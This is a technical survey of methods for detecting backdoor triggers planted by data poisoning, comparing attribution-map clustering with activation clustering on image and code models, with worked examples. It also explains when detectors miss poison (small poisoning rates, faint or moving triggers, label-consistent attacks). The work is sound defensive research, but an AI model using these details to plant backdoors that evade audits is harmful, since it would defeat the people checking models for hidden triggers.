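Euclidean distance works best when the trigger is always in the same place. Suppose two triggered images each have a 400-cell map with a total relevance of 1, all of it on the cell containing the trigger. The distance between the maps is 0 if the trigger is in the same cell in both images. If it has moved by even one cell, the distance is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, the same as if it had moved to the opposite corner.

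A clean image whose relevance is spread evenly over all 400 cells has a map at distance $\sqrt{1-1/400}$, or about 1.00, from either triggered map, so each triggered map is closer to the clean one than to the other triggered map. If an attacker put the trigger in a different place each time, the nearest-neighbour links would tend to connect triggered images to clean ones with diffuse maps. Cosine distance, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength, has the same problem, since it puts the two triggered maps 1 apart and each of them 0.95 from the clean one.

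Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this by comparing the internal layout of two maps. It treats each map as one unit of relevance distributed over the cells, and looks for the best way to match the relevance in one map with the relevance in the other. If $T_{ij}$ is the amount in cell $i$ of the first map that is matched with cell $j$ of the second, and $\delta$ is the distance between two cells of the same map, then

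$$GW^2=\min_T\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left(\delta_{ii'}-\delta_{jj'}\right)^2 T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

The formula uses only distances between cells of the same map. Moving or rotating the whole pattern doesn't change these distances, so the distance between two triggered maps is 0 wherever the trigger is. Differences in size also disappear if the auditor first rescales the distances within each map.

However, the auditor loses information about position, so a compact patch of relevance on a source tag can look the same as one on a horse's eye. This distance also takes a lot of computation, because every pair of maps needs its own optimisation, and a class of 1,300 images has 844,350 pairs. Anders and colleagues considered both distances and continued with the Euclidean one. That is a sensible choice for watermarks and borders, which tend to stay in the same place, but an attacker can vary the trigger's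 position.

### Relevance in hidden layers

A trigger that moves is easier to recognise inside the network. Relevance propagation passes through every layer on its way back to the pixels, so the auditor can stop early and cluster the relevance of hidden neurons. In image networks, these neurons form channels. All the neurons in a channel apply the same weights to different parts of the picture, so a channel that responds to a sticker responds to it anywhere. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest relevance in each channel:

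$$r_c=\max_{x,y} R_{c,x,y}$$

Here $R_{c,x,y}$ is the relevance of the neuron in channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$. This gives one number per channel, which indicates how much that channel's feature counted towards the label but not where it was. Researchers often call such features concepts and call this variant concept-level clustering.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that classifies skin lesions, using ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs in eight classes. Some photographs already included a ruler beside the lesion. The researchers also planted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, in 20% of the melanoma images. Clustering the input maps separated the images with the circle, which always surrounds the lesion in much the same way, but the ruler images were scattered across the plot. When they clustered relevance from a deep layer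 instead, the ruler images and the circle images each formed a group.

The planted circle worked much like a backdoor. When Pahde and colleagues added it to every test image, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%. The share of other lesions that the network classified as melanoma, which is the attack success rate, rose from 2% to 85%. The stronger label-consistent attacks also make the marked images harder to classify, which Pahde and colleagues did not do. Both kinds of clustering exposed the circle, but the evidence consists of plots and example images, without a count of how many affected images ended up in the cluster.

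A planted feature doesn't always look unusual. In a collection of heart recordings, Pahde and colleagues added a constant signal to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings with a particular condition. The altered recordings formed a coherent cluster in the middle of the class, so an auditor who inspected only the outlying clusters would have missed them. The same could easily happen with a backdoor that relabels images, because the poisoned images can make up a large share of the class. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor that Anders and colleagues planted, they made up about half of the resulting airplane class.

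Pahde and colleagues used another method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), to find the altered recordings. PCX models the relevance scores of a class as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and treats the centre of each as a typical strategy. One of these strategies relied on the planted signal. PCX helps here because it describes all the main strategies of a class, whether or not they are unusual.

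The best layer for clustering depends on the feature. Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to several layers of VGG16, a standard image network, for three ImageNet classes. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the clusters were most distinct at the input. The most distinct laptop cluster showed the same computer from the same angle on a white background, and the most distinct mountain-bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the clusters were most distinct at the fourth layer. The two most distinct showed ordinary trunks, and the third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the network had learned to associate with the label. They conclude that complex shortcuts tend to separate in deeper layers. Three classes are not much evidence, but the medical results support the same conclusion. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger should probably examine several layers.

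Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many recent image models, often have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied CLIP, a transformer-based model that scores how well an image matches a text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 30,000. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the score of one image by multiplying its activation $a_j$ by the rate at which the score $y$ changes with it:

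$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They flagged a feature if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average on a reference set, rather than clustering the images. The reference set should be free of the trigger, or its average will include the trigger's effect. But each image's contributions form a list of numbers, as its channel scores do, so an auditor could cluster them in the same way.

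### A test with ten images per group

The coloured digits and the black circle appeared in a fifth of a class's images. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on much smaller groups. They built datasets with two classes of 500 images each, and made an irrelevant feature almost always agree with the class. In one dataset, smiling faces nearly always had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one. Ten of the 500 images in a class broke the pattern. The researchers wanted to label these exceptions automatically, because several methods for correcting a model need such labels.

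They report what share of each group SpRAy found was correct. Converting these shares into counts gives the following results for the groups of ten:

| Dataset and class | Irrelevant feature | Images in the group found | Of these, true exceptions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, dark foreground | Background brightness | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, bright foreground | Background brightness | 11 | 9 |
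| Faces, not smiling | Strength of watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Faces, smiling | Strength of watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Tissue with cancer | Colour tint of the hospital | 11 | 8 |

All but one of the datasets also had a second version, in which only one class was strongly associated with the feature. In these versions, SpRAy again found nine of the ten exceptions among the squares and nine of ten in the tissue with cancer, but it produced no usable groups for the smiling faces. On another face dataset, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the irrelevant feature was gender, it failed in both versions. It also failed on the healthy tissue in the first version.

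These results are less impressive than they look in the table. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and tried many settings. Automatic clustering of the embedding almost never produced usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Only DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, occasionally worked. Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the feature could have reproduced the results. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and the last or second-to-last layer before the output usually worked best for the others.

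Sometimes SpRAy separated the images by a different feature. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, which stood out more than the tint. SpRAy often grouped the blond and non-blond faces by background colour. The model may have used these features, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but a conspicuous natural shortcut can distract an auditor from a planted one.

A trigger might be easier to find than these exceptions. The watermark was on every face and varied only in strength. The ten exceptions were images on which the usual shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, and their attribution maps may have had little in common. Delzer and Bender found that readable heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters, and that poor-looking ones sometimes did. They think the maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups. If a fixed sticker determines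 the label and enough images carry it, their maps should meet both conditions.

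## How to cluster hidden activations instead

An auditor can cluster a network's activations instead of attribution maps. This takes less computation, because the network already produces its activations when it classifies an image. As in SpRAy, the auditor analyses one class at a time.

### Why triggered images might stand apart

Activation-based methods rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in activation space, while examples of any other class form a single group. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) discusses two reasons to expect this separation.

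One reason is that the trigger has to outweigh the other features, as the sticker does on the stop sign. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies any feature that predicts the label well, and a trigger predicts it almost perfectly. Their detector found triggered images from the activations in later layers but not from the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the activations sorted almost 100% of the images correctly, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the pixels.

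The other reason is that the network learns a separate rule for triggered images. The trigger is enough to determine the label, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture, and nothing in training makes the activations of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) provide good evidence for this in *Demon in the Variant*. They put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from a single class (0.5% of the training set) and relabelled them as the target class. The network then assigned 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class, and 98.7% of triggered random images that belonged to no class.

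Both reasons are weaker for a label-consistent attack, in which the rest of the picture also supports the label. They are weaker still for a natural shortcut, which may be why Spectral Signatures detected Anders and colleagues' grey patch when it was used as a backdoor but not when it was used as a shortcut.

### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues published the simplest of these methods, Activation Clustering. The auditor

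1. trains the network on the whole training set, including any poison,
2. runs it on every training example and records the activations of the last hidden layer,
3. reduces the activation vectors of each class to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another,
4. splits each class in two with k-means, and
5. decides whether either half is poison.

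The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean. Chen and colleagues propose three tests, the quickest of which compares the sizes of the clusters. In their experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. To use this test, the auditor has to assume that the poison makes up less than some share of the class.

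Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the other one. The score was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

The most reliable test was to remove a cluster, train a new network without it, and see how that network classifies the removed images. It should still classify most ordinary speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but not most stop signs that were relabelled as speed-limit signs. The auditor flags the cluster if the new network assigns more of its images to some other class than to their labelled class. The test requires retraining for every suspicious cluster, and because it relies on wrong labels, it might well miss a label-consistent attack, whose images are correctly labelled.

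Activation Clustering separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews when 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with relabelled 4s, 5s and 6s. They suggest that a network has to learn the difference between a 4 and a 7, but not the differences among the merged digits.

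However, these poisoning rates are high. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) found that the method failed when less than 10% of the class was poisoned. Above 50%, it flagged the clean images because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

A small example shows how k-means can miss a small group. Suppose a class contains ten images and the layer has two neurons. The first responds to an ordinary feature, such as the direction a horse faces, and the second responds mainly to the trigger. The eight clean images have the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), two of each, and both triggered images have (0, 5). K-means looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. Separating the triggered images gives the minimum total, 16,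 so k-means finds them.

Suppose the clean images vary more, with first activations of 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. Separating the triggered images gives a total of 80, but splitting the class into left-facing and right-facing horses gives only 53.3. K-means therefore makes the second split and groups both triggered images with half of the clean ones. Independent component analysis can reduce this problem by putting the directions on a common scale, but separating a smaller poisoned group lowers the total by less.

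### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures, the method that Tran and colleagues introduced, gives each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let $r_i$ be the activation vector of example $i$, $\bar r$ the average over its class, and $v$ the direction, with length 1, along which the class varies most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

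The auditor estimates the largest number of poisoned examples that a class might contain, removes 1.5 times that number of the highest-scoring examples from every class, and retrains the network.

In the ten-image class above, the average is (0, 1) and the scores are as follows:

| | Clean images vary little | Clean images vary a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activations | (±1, ±1) | (±3, ±1) |
| Triggered activations | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
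| Variance of first neuron | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Variance of second neuron | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Direction used for the score | second neuron | first neuron |
| Scores of clean images | 0 or 4 | 9 |
| Scores of triggered images | 16 | 0 |

When the clean images vary a lot, the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the trigger. The triggered images get the lowest possible score, and the auditor removes only clean ones.

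Tran and colleagues derived a condition under which this can't happen. If poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, the score separates the groups almost completely when

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average activation vectors of the groups. The gap between the averages adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times its square to the variance along the line joining them, and this has to exceed the natural variation. If 10% of the class is poison, a gap of 7.7 standard deviations is enough. If the share is 2.9%, as with 150 relabelled images in a CIFAR-10 class, the condition requires about 14. It is stricter than necessary. The first column of the table narrowly fails it, with a squared gap of 25 against a required 30, but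 the method still works there.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 relabelled images to a class. The method left at most 57 of them in the training data, and usually fewer than ten. The retrained networks misclassified triggered images hardly more often than a network trained on clean data. The method also worked on a merged class of cats and dogs.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that Spectral Signatures fails when fewer images are poisoned. With a single coloured pixel as the trigger and 500 poisoned images, the method cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%, but with 250 it barely changed the rate. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83% because the method removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

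Researchers have since applied the method outside computer vision. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses it on models that process program code. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for every attack on these models to succeed on all triggered inputs.

### Better models of the clean data

SPECTRE corrects for natural variation before scoring. The auditor first reduces the activation vectors of a class to the $k$ directions of greatest variance. The auditor then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust statistics, which limit how much a small share of unusual points can distort the result. Finally, the auditor whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction.

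In the second column of the table, whitening divides the first activation by 3. The clean images return to (±1, ±1) and the triggered ones stay at (0, 5), so the trigger direction has the greatest variance again.

The score also differs from that of Spectral Signatures. Let $z_i$ be the whitened vector of example $i$, $\Sigma$ the average of $z_i z_i^{\top}$ over the class, $\|\Sigma\|$ its largest eigenvalue and $I$ the identity matrix. Then

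$$\tau_i=\frac{z_i^{\top}Q\,z_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma-I)}{\|\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

All directions count equally when $\alpha=0$, and only the direction of greatest variance counts when $\alpha$ is very large. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives most of the weight to the leading directions without relying on just one. In the example, the clean images score 1 and the triggered ones score 24.6. The auditor repeats the procedure for every class with different values of $k$, and treats the class with the highest average score as the target.

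SPECTRE's detection rate depends heavily on estimating the covariance robustly. On the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it found none without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust estimate. In each of three label-consistent attacks, SPECTRE found all 62 poisoned images and Spectral Signatures found none. K-means clustering found between two and five, even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of the two clusters to search.

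SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), the defence that Tang and colleagues proposed, learns what normal variation looks like from a trusted set, which was 1% to 10% of the size of the training set in their experiments. It assumes that each activation vector is the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, which follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. A clean class then has one identity, while a target class has two:

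$$r_i=\mu_1+e_i\ \text{ for clean images},\qquad r_i=\mu_2+e_i\ \text{ for triggered images}$$

To find the two groups, SCAn first divides the class at random and estimates an identity for each part. It then reassigns every image to the identity that fits it better, given the normal variation, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well one identity and two identities explain the data, and the auditor flags the class if two explain it clearly better.

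The assumption that images vary in the same way within every class is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for CIFAR-10, which has classes as different as frogs and ships. Guo and colleagues found that SCAn performed badly when the trigger was a slight warping of the whole image. SCAn is also slow when the vectors are long, and ran for more than seven days with 9,216 activations per image.

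### Testing what a cluster does

Guo and colleagues object that clean classes often form several clusters too, so finding a cluster doesn't show that it contains poisoned data. Their method, CCA-UD, tests whether the activations that distinguish a cluster can change the network's answer on other images.

The auditor reduces the activations of a class to two dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with DBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. In the reported settings, a cluster must contain at least one point that has 20 points, including itself, within a distance of 0.8. The auditor automatically counts points that belong to no cluster as poison, so the method may still catch a very small triggered group if it lies far enough from the clean images.

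For each cluster, the auditor returns to the full activation vectors and computes the difference between the cluster's average and the average of trusted examples of the same class:

$$\beta=\bar r_{\text{cluster}}-\bar r_{\text{trusted}}$$

The auditor adds $\beta$ to the activations of trusted images from all the other classes, sets any negative values to zero, and passes the results through the rest of the network. If the network then assigns enough of these images to the cluster's class, the cluster is suspicious. In the ten-image example, $\beta$ for the triggered cluster is (0, 5), so adding it gives an ordinary image the trigger's signal. For a cluster of right-facing horses, $\beta$ is (3, 0), and adding it should not make the network classify a car as a horse.

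Guo and colleagues chose the threshold so that the method would flag about 5% of trusted examples. On CIFAR-10, the method therefore flagged a cluster if its $\beta$ moved as few as 2% of the images to the cluster's class.

On handwritten digits, CCA-UD found 97% to 98% of the poisoned images in three attacks, one of them label-consistent, with a false positive rate of about 5%. On CIFAR-10, it found 99.6% with a false positive rate of 0.2%, while SCAn found 77.5%. But poisoned images made up at least 9.6% of the target class in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so these results are little evidence of how well CCA-UD finds groups as small as 2% or 3%.

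### A comparison with 150 poisoned images

Qi and colleagues tested four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. They used six existing attacks, which succeeded on 89% to almost 100% of triggered images without a defence. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Trigger | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
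|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| ISSBA | Invisible, different for each image | 64% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | 88% | 31% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | Mark on correctly labelled images | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| TaCT | Works only on images from one class | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

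SPECTRE was clearly the best. It removed only 0.2% of the clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 7.7%. Spectral Signatures removed over 4% of the clean images because it removes the same number of images from every class.

Activation Clustering found all the poisoned images with BadNets and none with Blend or ISSBA. The values near 33% and 67% in the table probably mean that a method succeeded in only one or two of the three runs. Qi and colleagues used the true labels to calculate silhouette scores, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 across the six attacks, with 0.39 for ISSBA. K-means can therefore miss triggered images even when they are separate from clean ones.

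Removing most of the poisoned images does not always disable the backdoor. Spectral Signatures removed 88% of them in the Dynamic attack, leaving about 18, and the retrained network still misclassified 72% of triggered images. In the ISSBA attack it left about 55 poisoned images, but the attack stopped working.

These are best-case figures. Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images. They also trained each network with and without random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops, and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

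The ranking also depends on the data. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, Activation Clustering removed 85% to 100% of the poison for Blend, BadNets, Dynamic and the label-consistent attack, but still none for ISSBA. On a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed all the poison for BadNets and none for Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. It removes images only from the class with the highest score, so it probably chose the wrong class in those three cases. Spectral Signatures removed 71% to 100% of the poison on the same data, but also 18% to 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 do not reliably predict its performance on other datasets. All these figures are also for attacks that were not adapted to defeat it.

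### What the auditor needs and gets

All five methods require access to the training set and to the activations inside the network. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Trusted set | Estimate of how much poison there is |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | No | Only if the auditor judges clusters by size |
| Spectral Signatures | No | Yes |
| SPECTRE | No | Yes |
| SCAn | Yes | No |
| CCA-UD | Yes | No |

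An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor can hardly estimate the amount of poison. Spectral Signatures removes a preset number of images even from a clean dataset, so flagged images are not evidence of an attack. A trusted set is easier to obtain if someone can check a few hundred images by hand, although poisoned images from a label-consistent attack with a faint trigger could pass that check.

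The auditor gets a list of unusual examples, but not the feature that makes them unusual. Looking at the images is enough to spot a yellow square on a stop sign, but the auditor may miss a faint picture blended into the whole image. CCA-UD also provides $\beta$, which describes what distinguishes the cluster, but as a list of activations rather than a picture of the trigger.

Chen and colleagues suggest summarising each cluster. For images, they average the pictures in it, which makes a mark visible if it is always in the same place. For text, they extract the words typical of each cluster. They had poisoned film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. In one cluster of 479 reviews, the signature was at the top of the word list, followed by words such as "good" and "fun". This works for a fixed word or patch. If the trigger moves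 around the image, averaging will blur it, and the auditor needs another way to find which part of each flagged image the network used.

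## The two kinds of clustering tested on planted image triggers

Clustering attribution maps could separate the poisoned images and show where the trigger is, even if its position varies between images. In the most direct comparison of the two approaches, Schulth and colleagues tested whether clustering attribution maps also finds more of the poisoned images than clustering activations does.

### A sticker on speed-limit signs

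The experiments used a German collection of more than 52,000 traffic-sign images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 43 classes. The main attack added a yellow-green sticker of three by three pixels to 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h. The sticker's position varied at random within a small window in the centre of the image. A label-consistent attack distorted some 80 km/h signs, added the sticker and kept the correct label.

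Heatmap Clustering explains the score for "80 km/h" with relevance propagation and keeps the pixels that account for 99% of the relevance. It then splits the class in two with k-means, comparing the maps by Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which ignores position. The comparison method ran k-means on activations reduced to ten numbers, as in Activation Clustering. Clustering the raw pixels found only about half of the poisoned images, even when they made up a third of the class.

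The table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found, followed by the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Poison in target class | Activation Clustering: found / false alarms | Heatmap Clustering: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | 33% | 91% / 3% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Relabelled | 15% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 0% |
| Relabelled | 10% | 96% / 14% | 93% / 0% |
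| Relabelled | 5% | 21% / 40% | 91% / 0.1% |
| Relabelled | 2% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 46% |
| Label-consistent | 33% | 97% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Label-consistent | 15% | 89% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Label-consistent | 10% | 90% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 84% / 0.1% | 96% / 0% |
| Label-consistent | 2% | 100% / 45% | 100% / 46% |

The two methods differ most on relabelled images at a 5% poisoning rate. The percentages fit a class with 1,650 clean images and 87 poisoned ones, with Heatmap Clustering finding 79 of the poisoned images and Activation Clustering finding 18. At 10% and 15%, Activation Clustering found nearly all the poisoned images but also flagged hundreds of clean ones, while Heatmap Clustering flagged no clean images.

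Activation Clustering did surprisingly well on the label-consistent attack, finding 84% of the poison at 5%. The distortion may explain this, because distorted signs probably produce different activations from ordinary signs even without the sticker.

### Why both methods failed at 2%

With 2% of the class poisoned and relabelled, both methods found none of the poisoned images, although the attack succeeded on every triggered test image. K-means with two clusters always splits the class in two, and both methods split the clean images roughly in half. The methods flagged the smaller cluster, but all the poisoned images were in the larger one.

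In the label-consistent attack at 2%, the poisoned images fell into the smaller half instead, so both methods flagged 100% of them. This is hardly better, because in a class of 1,000 images the auditor would flag about 440 clean images along with the 20 poisoned ones.

A short calculation shows how far a small group must stand apart for k-means to isolate it. Suppose that poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of a class of $n$ images, and that its average lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the average of the clean images. Putting the poison in its own cluster lowers the total squared distance that k-means minimises by

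$$n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

Alternatively, k-means can split the clean images into two equal halves, for example light and dark signs. If the averages of the halves are $\delta$ apart, this lowers the total by about $n\delta^2/4$. K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poison only if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\delta} > \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

| Poison in target class | How many times larger the gap to the poison must be |
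|---|---|
| 33% | 1.1 |
| 15% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 2% | 3.6 |

Heatmap Clustering succeeded at 5% and failed at 2%, which suggests that the gap between poisoned and clean maps was between 2.3 and 3.6 times the natural one. The same reasoning gives roughly 1.7 to 2.3 for activations. These figures are rough, since the formula assumes Euclidean distance and k-means doesn't always find the best split. But they fit the pattern in the table and suggest that the sticker stood out more in the attribution maps than in the activations.

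The failure at 2% may therefore come from using k-means with two clusters rather than from the maps. With ten neighbours per image, a group needs at least 11 images to separate fully in SpRAy's graph, and there were about 34 poisoned images. SpRAy might have separated them, but Schulth and colleagues did not try it.

### Fainter stickers

Schulth and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that Heatmap Clustering consistently performs better. At 10%, Activation Clustering found slightly more of the relabelled poison (96% against 93%), though with many more false alarms. The clearer exception is a label-consistent attack with a fainter sticker. They raised or lowered each colour value in the nine pixels by a fixed amount out of 255, called the amplitude, instead of replacing the pixels. They poisoned a third of the class and measured the attack success rate with the full-strength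 sticker.

| Amplitude | Attack success rate | Activation Clustering: found / false alarms | Heatmap Clustering: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99% | 98% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| 64 | 78% | 90% / 7% | 74% / 1% |
| 32 | 26% | 74% / 19% | 58% / 7% |

At amplitude 64, Heatmap Clustering missed about 141 of 544 poisoned images and Activation Clustering missed 52. Activation Clustering also classified more images correctly overall, 92.1% against 90.8%. For an auditor who wants to remove a backdoor, missing poisoned images usually matters more than discarding a few clean ones. With the full-strength sticker, about 33 label-consistent images were enough to give the backdoor an 84% success rate. A fainter sticker probably needs more, but the 141 missed images could well be enough to keep the backdoor working.

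The falling success rate suggests that the network relied less on the fainter stickers, so the maps would assign them less relevance. The activations may still contain traces of the distortion, even if those traces did not affect the answer. If this is right, attribution clustering is better at finding triggers the network relies on heavily, while activation clustering can also detect poisoned images that are merely unusual.

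### One small network

Most of the figures, including the 91% against 21% at 5% poisoning, come from a single run. Schulth and colleagues repeated only the label-consistent attack, ten times each at 33% and 15% poisoning, varying the sticker positions and the poisoned images. Heatmap Clustering found over 99% of the poison on average, with almost no false alarms. Activation Clustering found 94% and 97%, but it wrongly flagged 13% and 17% of the clean images, having flagged none in the single runs. The repeats clearly favour Heatmap Clustering, but they also show that a single run of Activation Clustering can be very misleading.

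The comparison also changed two things at once, because Heatmap Clustering used attribution maps instead of activations and Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead of Euclidean distance. The sticker's position varied, so the change of distance alone may account for part of the advantage. A run with attribution maps and Euclidean distance would have shown how much.

The auditors already knew which class was poisoned. In a real audit, they would have to examine all 43 classes. The network was a cut-down version of Inception, a standard image classifier, and had about one million parameters instead of 24 million. Relevance propagation also needs rules for every type of layer, so it is harder to apply to a new network.

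Heatmap Clustering took far longer, because the computation needed for each distance grows with the square of the number of pixels kept. Schulth and colleagues suggest running Activation Clustering first, then examining only the classes that split suspiciously. That would save time, but the first step would probably miss the cases where Heatmap Clustering helps most. At 5%, Activation Clustering split the class roughly 60 to 40, much as it might split a clean one.

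No one appears to have independently replicated Heatmap Clustering. The result is promising evidence that attribution maps can separate a small, strong trigger better than activations can, but it comes from one dataset and one small network.

### The same patch as a backdoor and as a shortcut

Anders and colleagues made the reverse comparison with their grey patch, which Spectral Signatures detected perfectly when it was a backdoor but hardly at all when it was a shortcut. They took this as a reason to use attribution maps for shortcuts. But they did not run SpRAy on either network, so the experiment does not show that attribution maps would have done better on the shortcut, or as well on the backdoor.

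The perfect score on the backdoor is puzzling, because the poison made up about half of the target class. Spectral Signatures scores an image by its squared distance from the class average along one direction. If that direction runs from the clean images to the poisoned ones, the typical scores are

$$\tau_{\text{poison}} = (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2, \qquad \tau_{\text{clean}} = \varepsilon^2\Delta^2$$

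When poison is rare, the average lies close to the clean images, so the poisoned images get high scores. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups and their scores are equal. If at least half the images are poisoned and all the poisoned images lie on the same side of the average, a perfect AUROC is impossible, because the total distance from the average must be the same on both sides. The poisoned images, which came from several classes, may have lain on both sides of the airplanes, or the calculation may have differed from the published description.

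Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. He added a bright 3×3-pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images from other classes and relabelled them, then trained five networks at each poisoning rate. These networks classified about 76% of clean images correctly, while those trained by Anders and colleagues classified less than half correctly. The attack succeeded on 92% to 97% of triggered images.

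| Poison in whole training set | Poison in target class | Expected ratio of poisoned to clean scores | Spectral Signatures: AUROC | Highest possible AUROC | Activation Clustering: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 100 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0% |

Tamang replaced each score with its rank within the class, so even a perfect ordering of the target class can't give an AUROC of 1.0. The fifth column accounts for this. Spectral Signatures came close to the maximum at the two lower rates but collapsed at 10%. The formula above predicts this collapse, which Tamang calls unexplained.

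Activation Clustering failed at 10% poisoning because Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained at most 35% of the class, a rule meant to avoid flagging clean classes. With half of the class poisoned, neither cluster was small enough, so the method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Despite this rule, two of the five runs on CIFAR-10 without any poison flagged about 3% of the images.

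Activation Clustering worked with much less poison on chest X-rays than on traffic signs. It found an average of 99.6% of the 47 poisoned X-rays, which made up only 3.7% of the target class, whereas it found 21% of the poisoned traffic signs when they made up 5% of the class. X-rays of healthy chests look much alike, so k-means is less likely to split the class by natural variation instead of by poisoning. An auditor can't rely on a fixed minimum poisoning rate for either method, because the minimum depends on how varied the clean images are.

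The failure on the shortcut is easier to interpret. The patch was on a quarter of the airplanes, so if it had produced the main direction of variation, marked images would have scored about nine times as high as the others. They scored no higher, so something else varied more. The contrast between the two features is probably real, but this backdoor experiment is weak evidence of its size.

### SpRAy on a backdoor

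*This looks more like that* (2021) directly tests SpRAy on a backdoor. The network classified traffic signs by comparing them with learned examples called prototypes, and 15% of the training data contained a backdoor that made stop signs count as speed-limit signs. SpRAy's F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned images it found with the share of flagged images that were poisoned, was 0.91 out of a possible 1.

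In a test with a shortcut instead of a backdoor, SpRAy scored only 0.04 and put almost all the images into one cluster. It can therefore fail on the kind of feature it was designed to find, although it separated most of the coloured digits.

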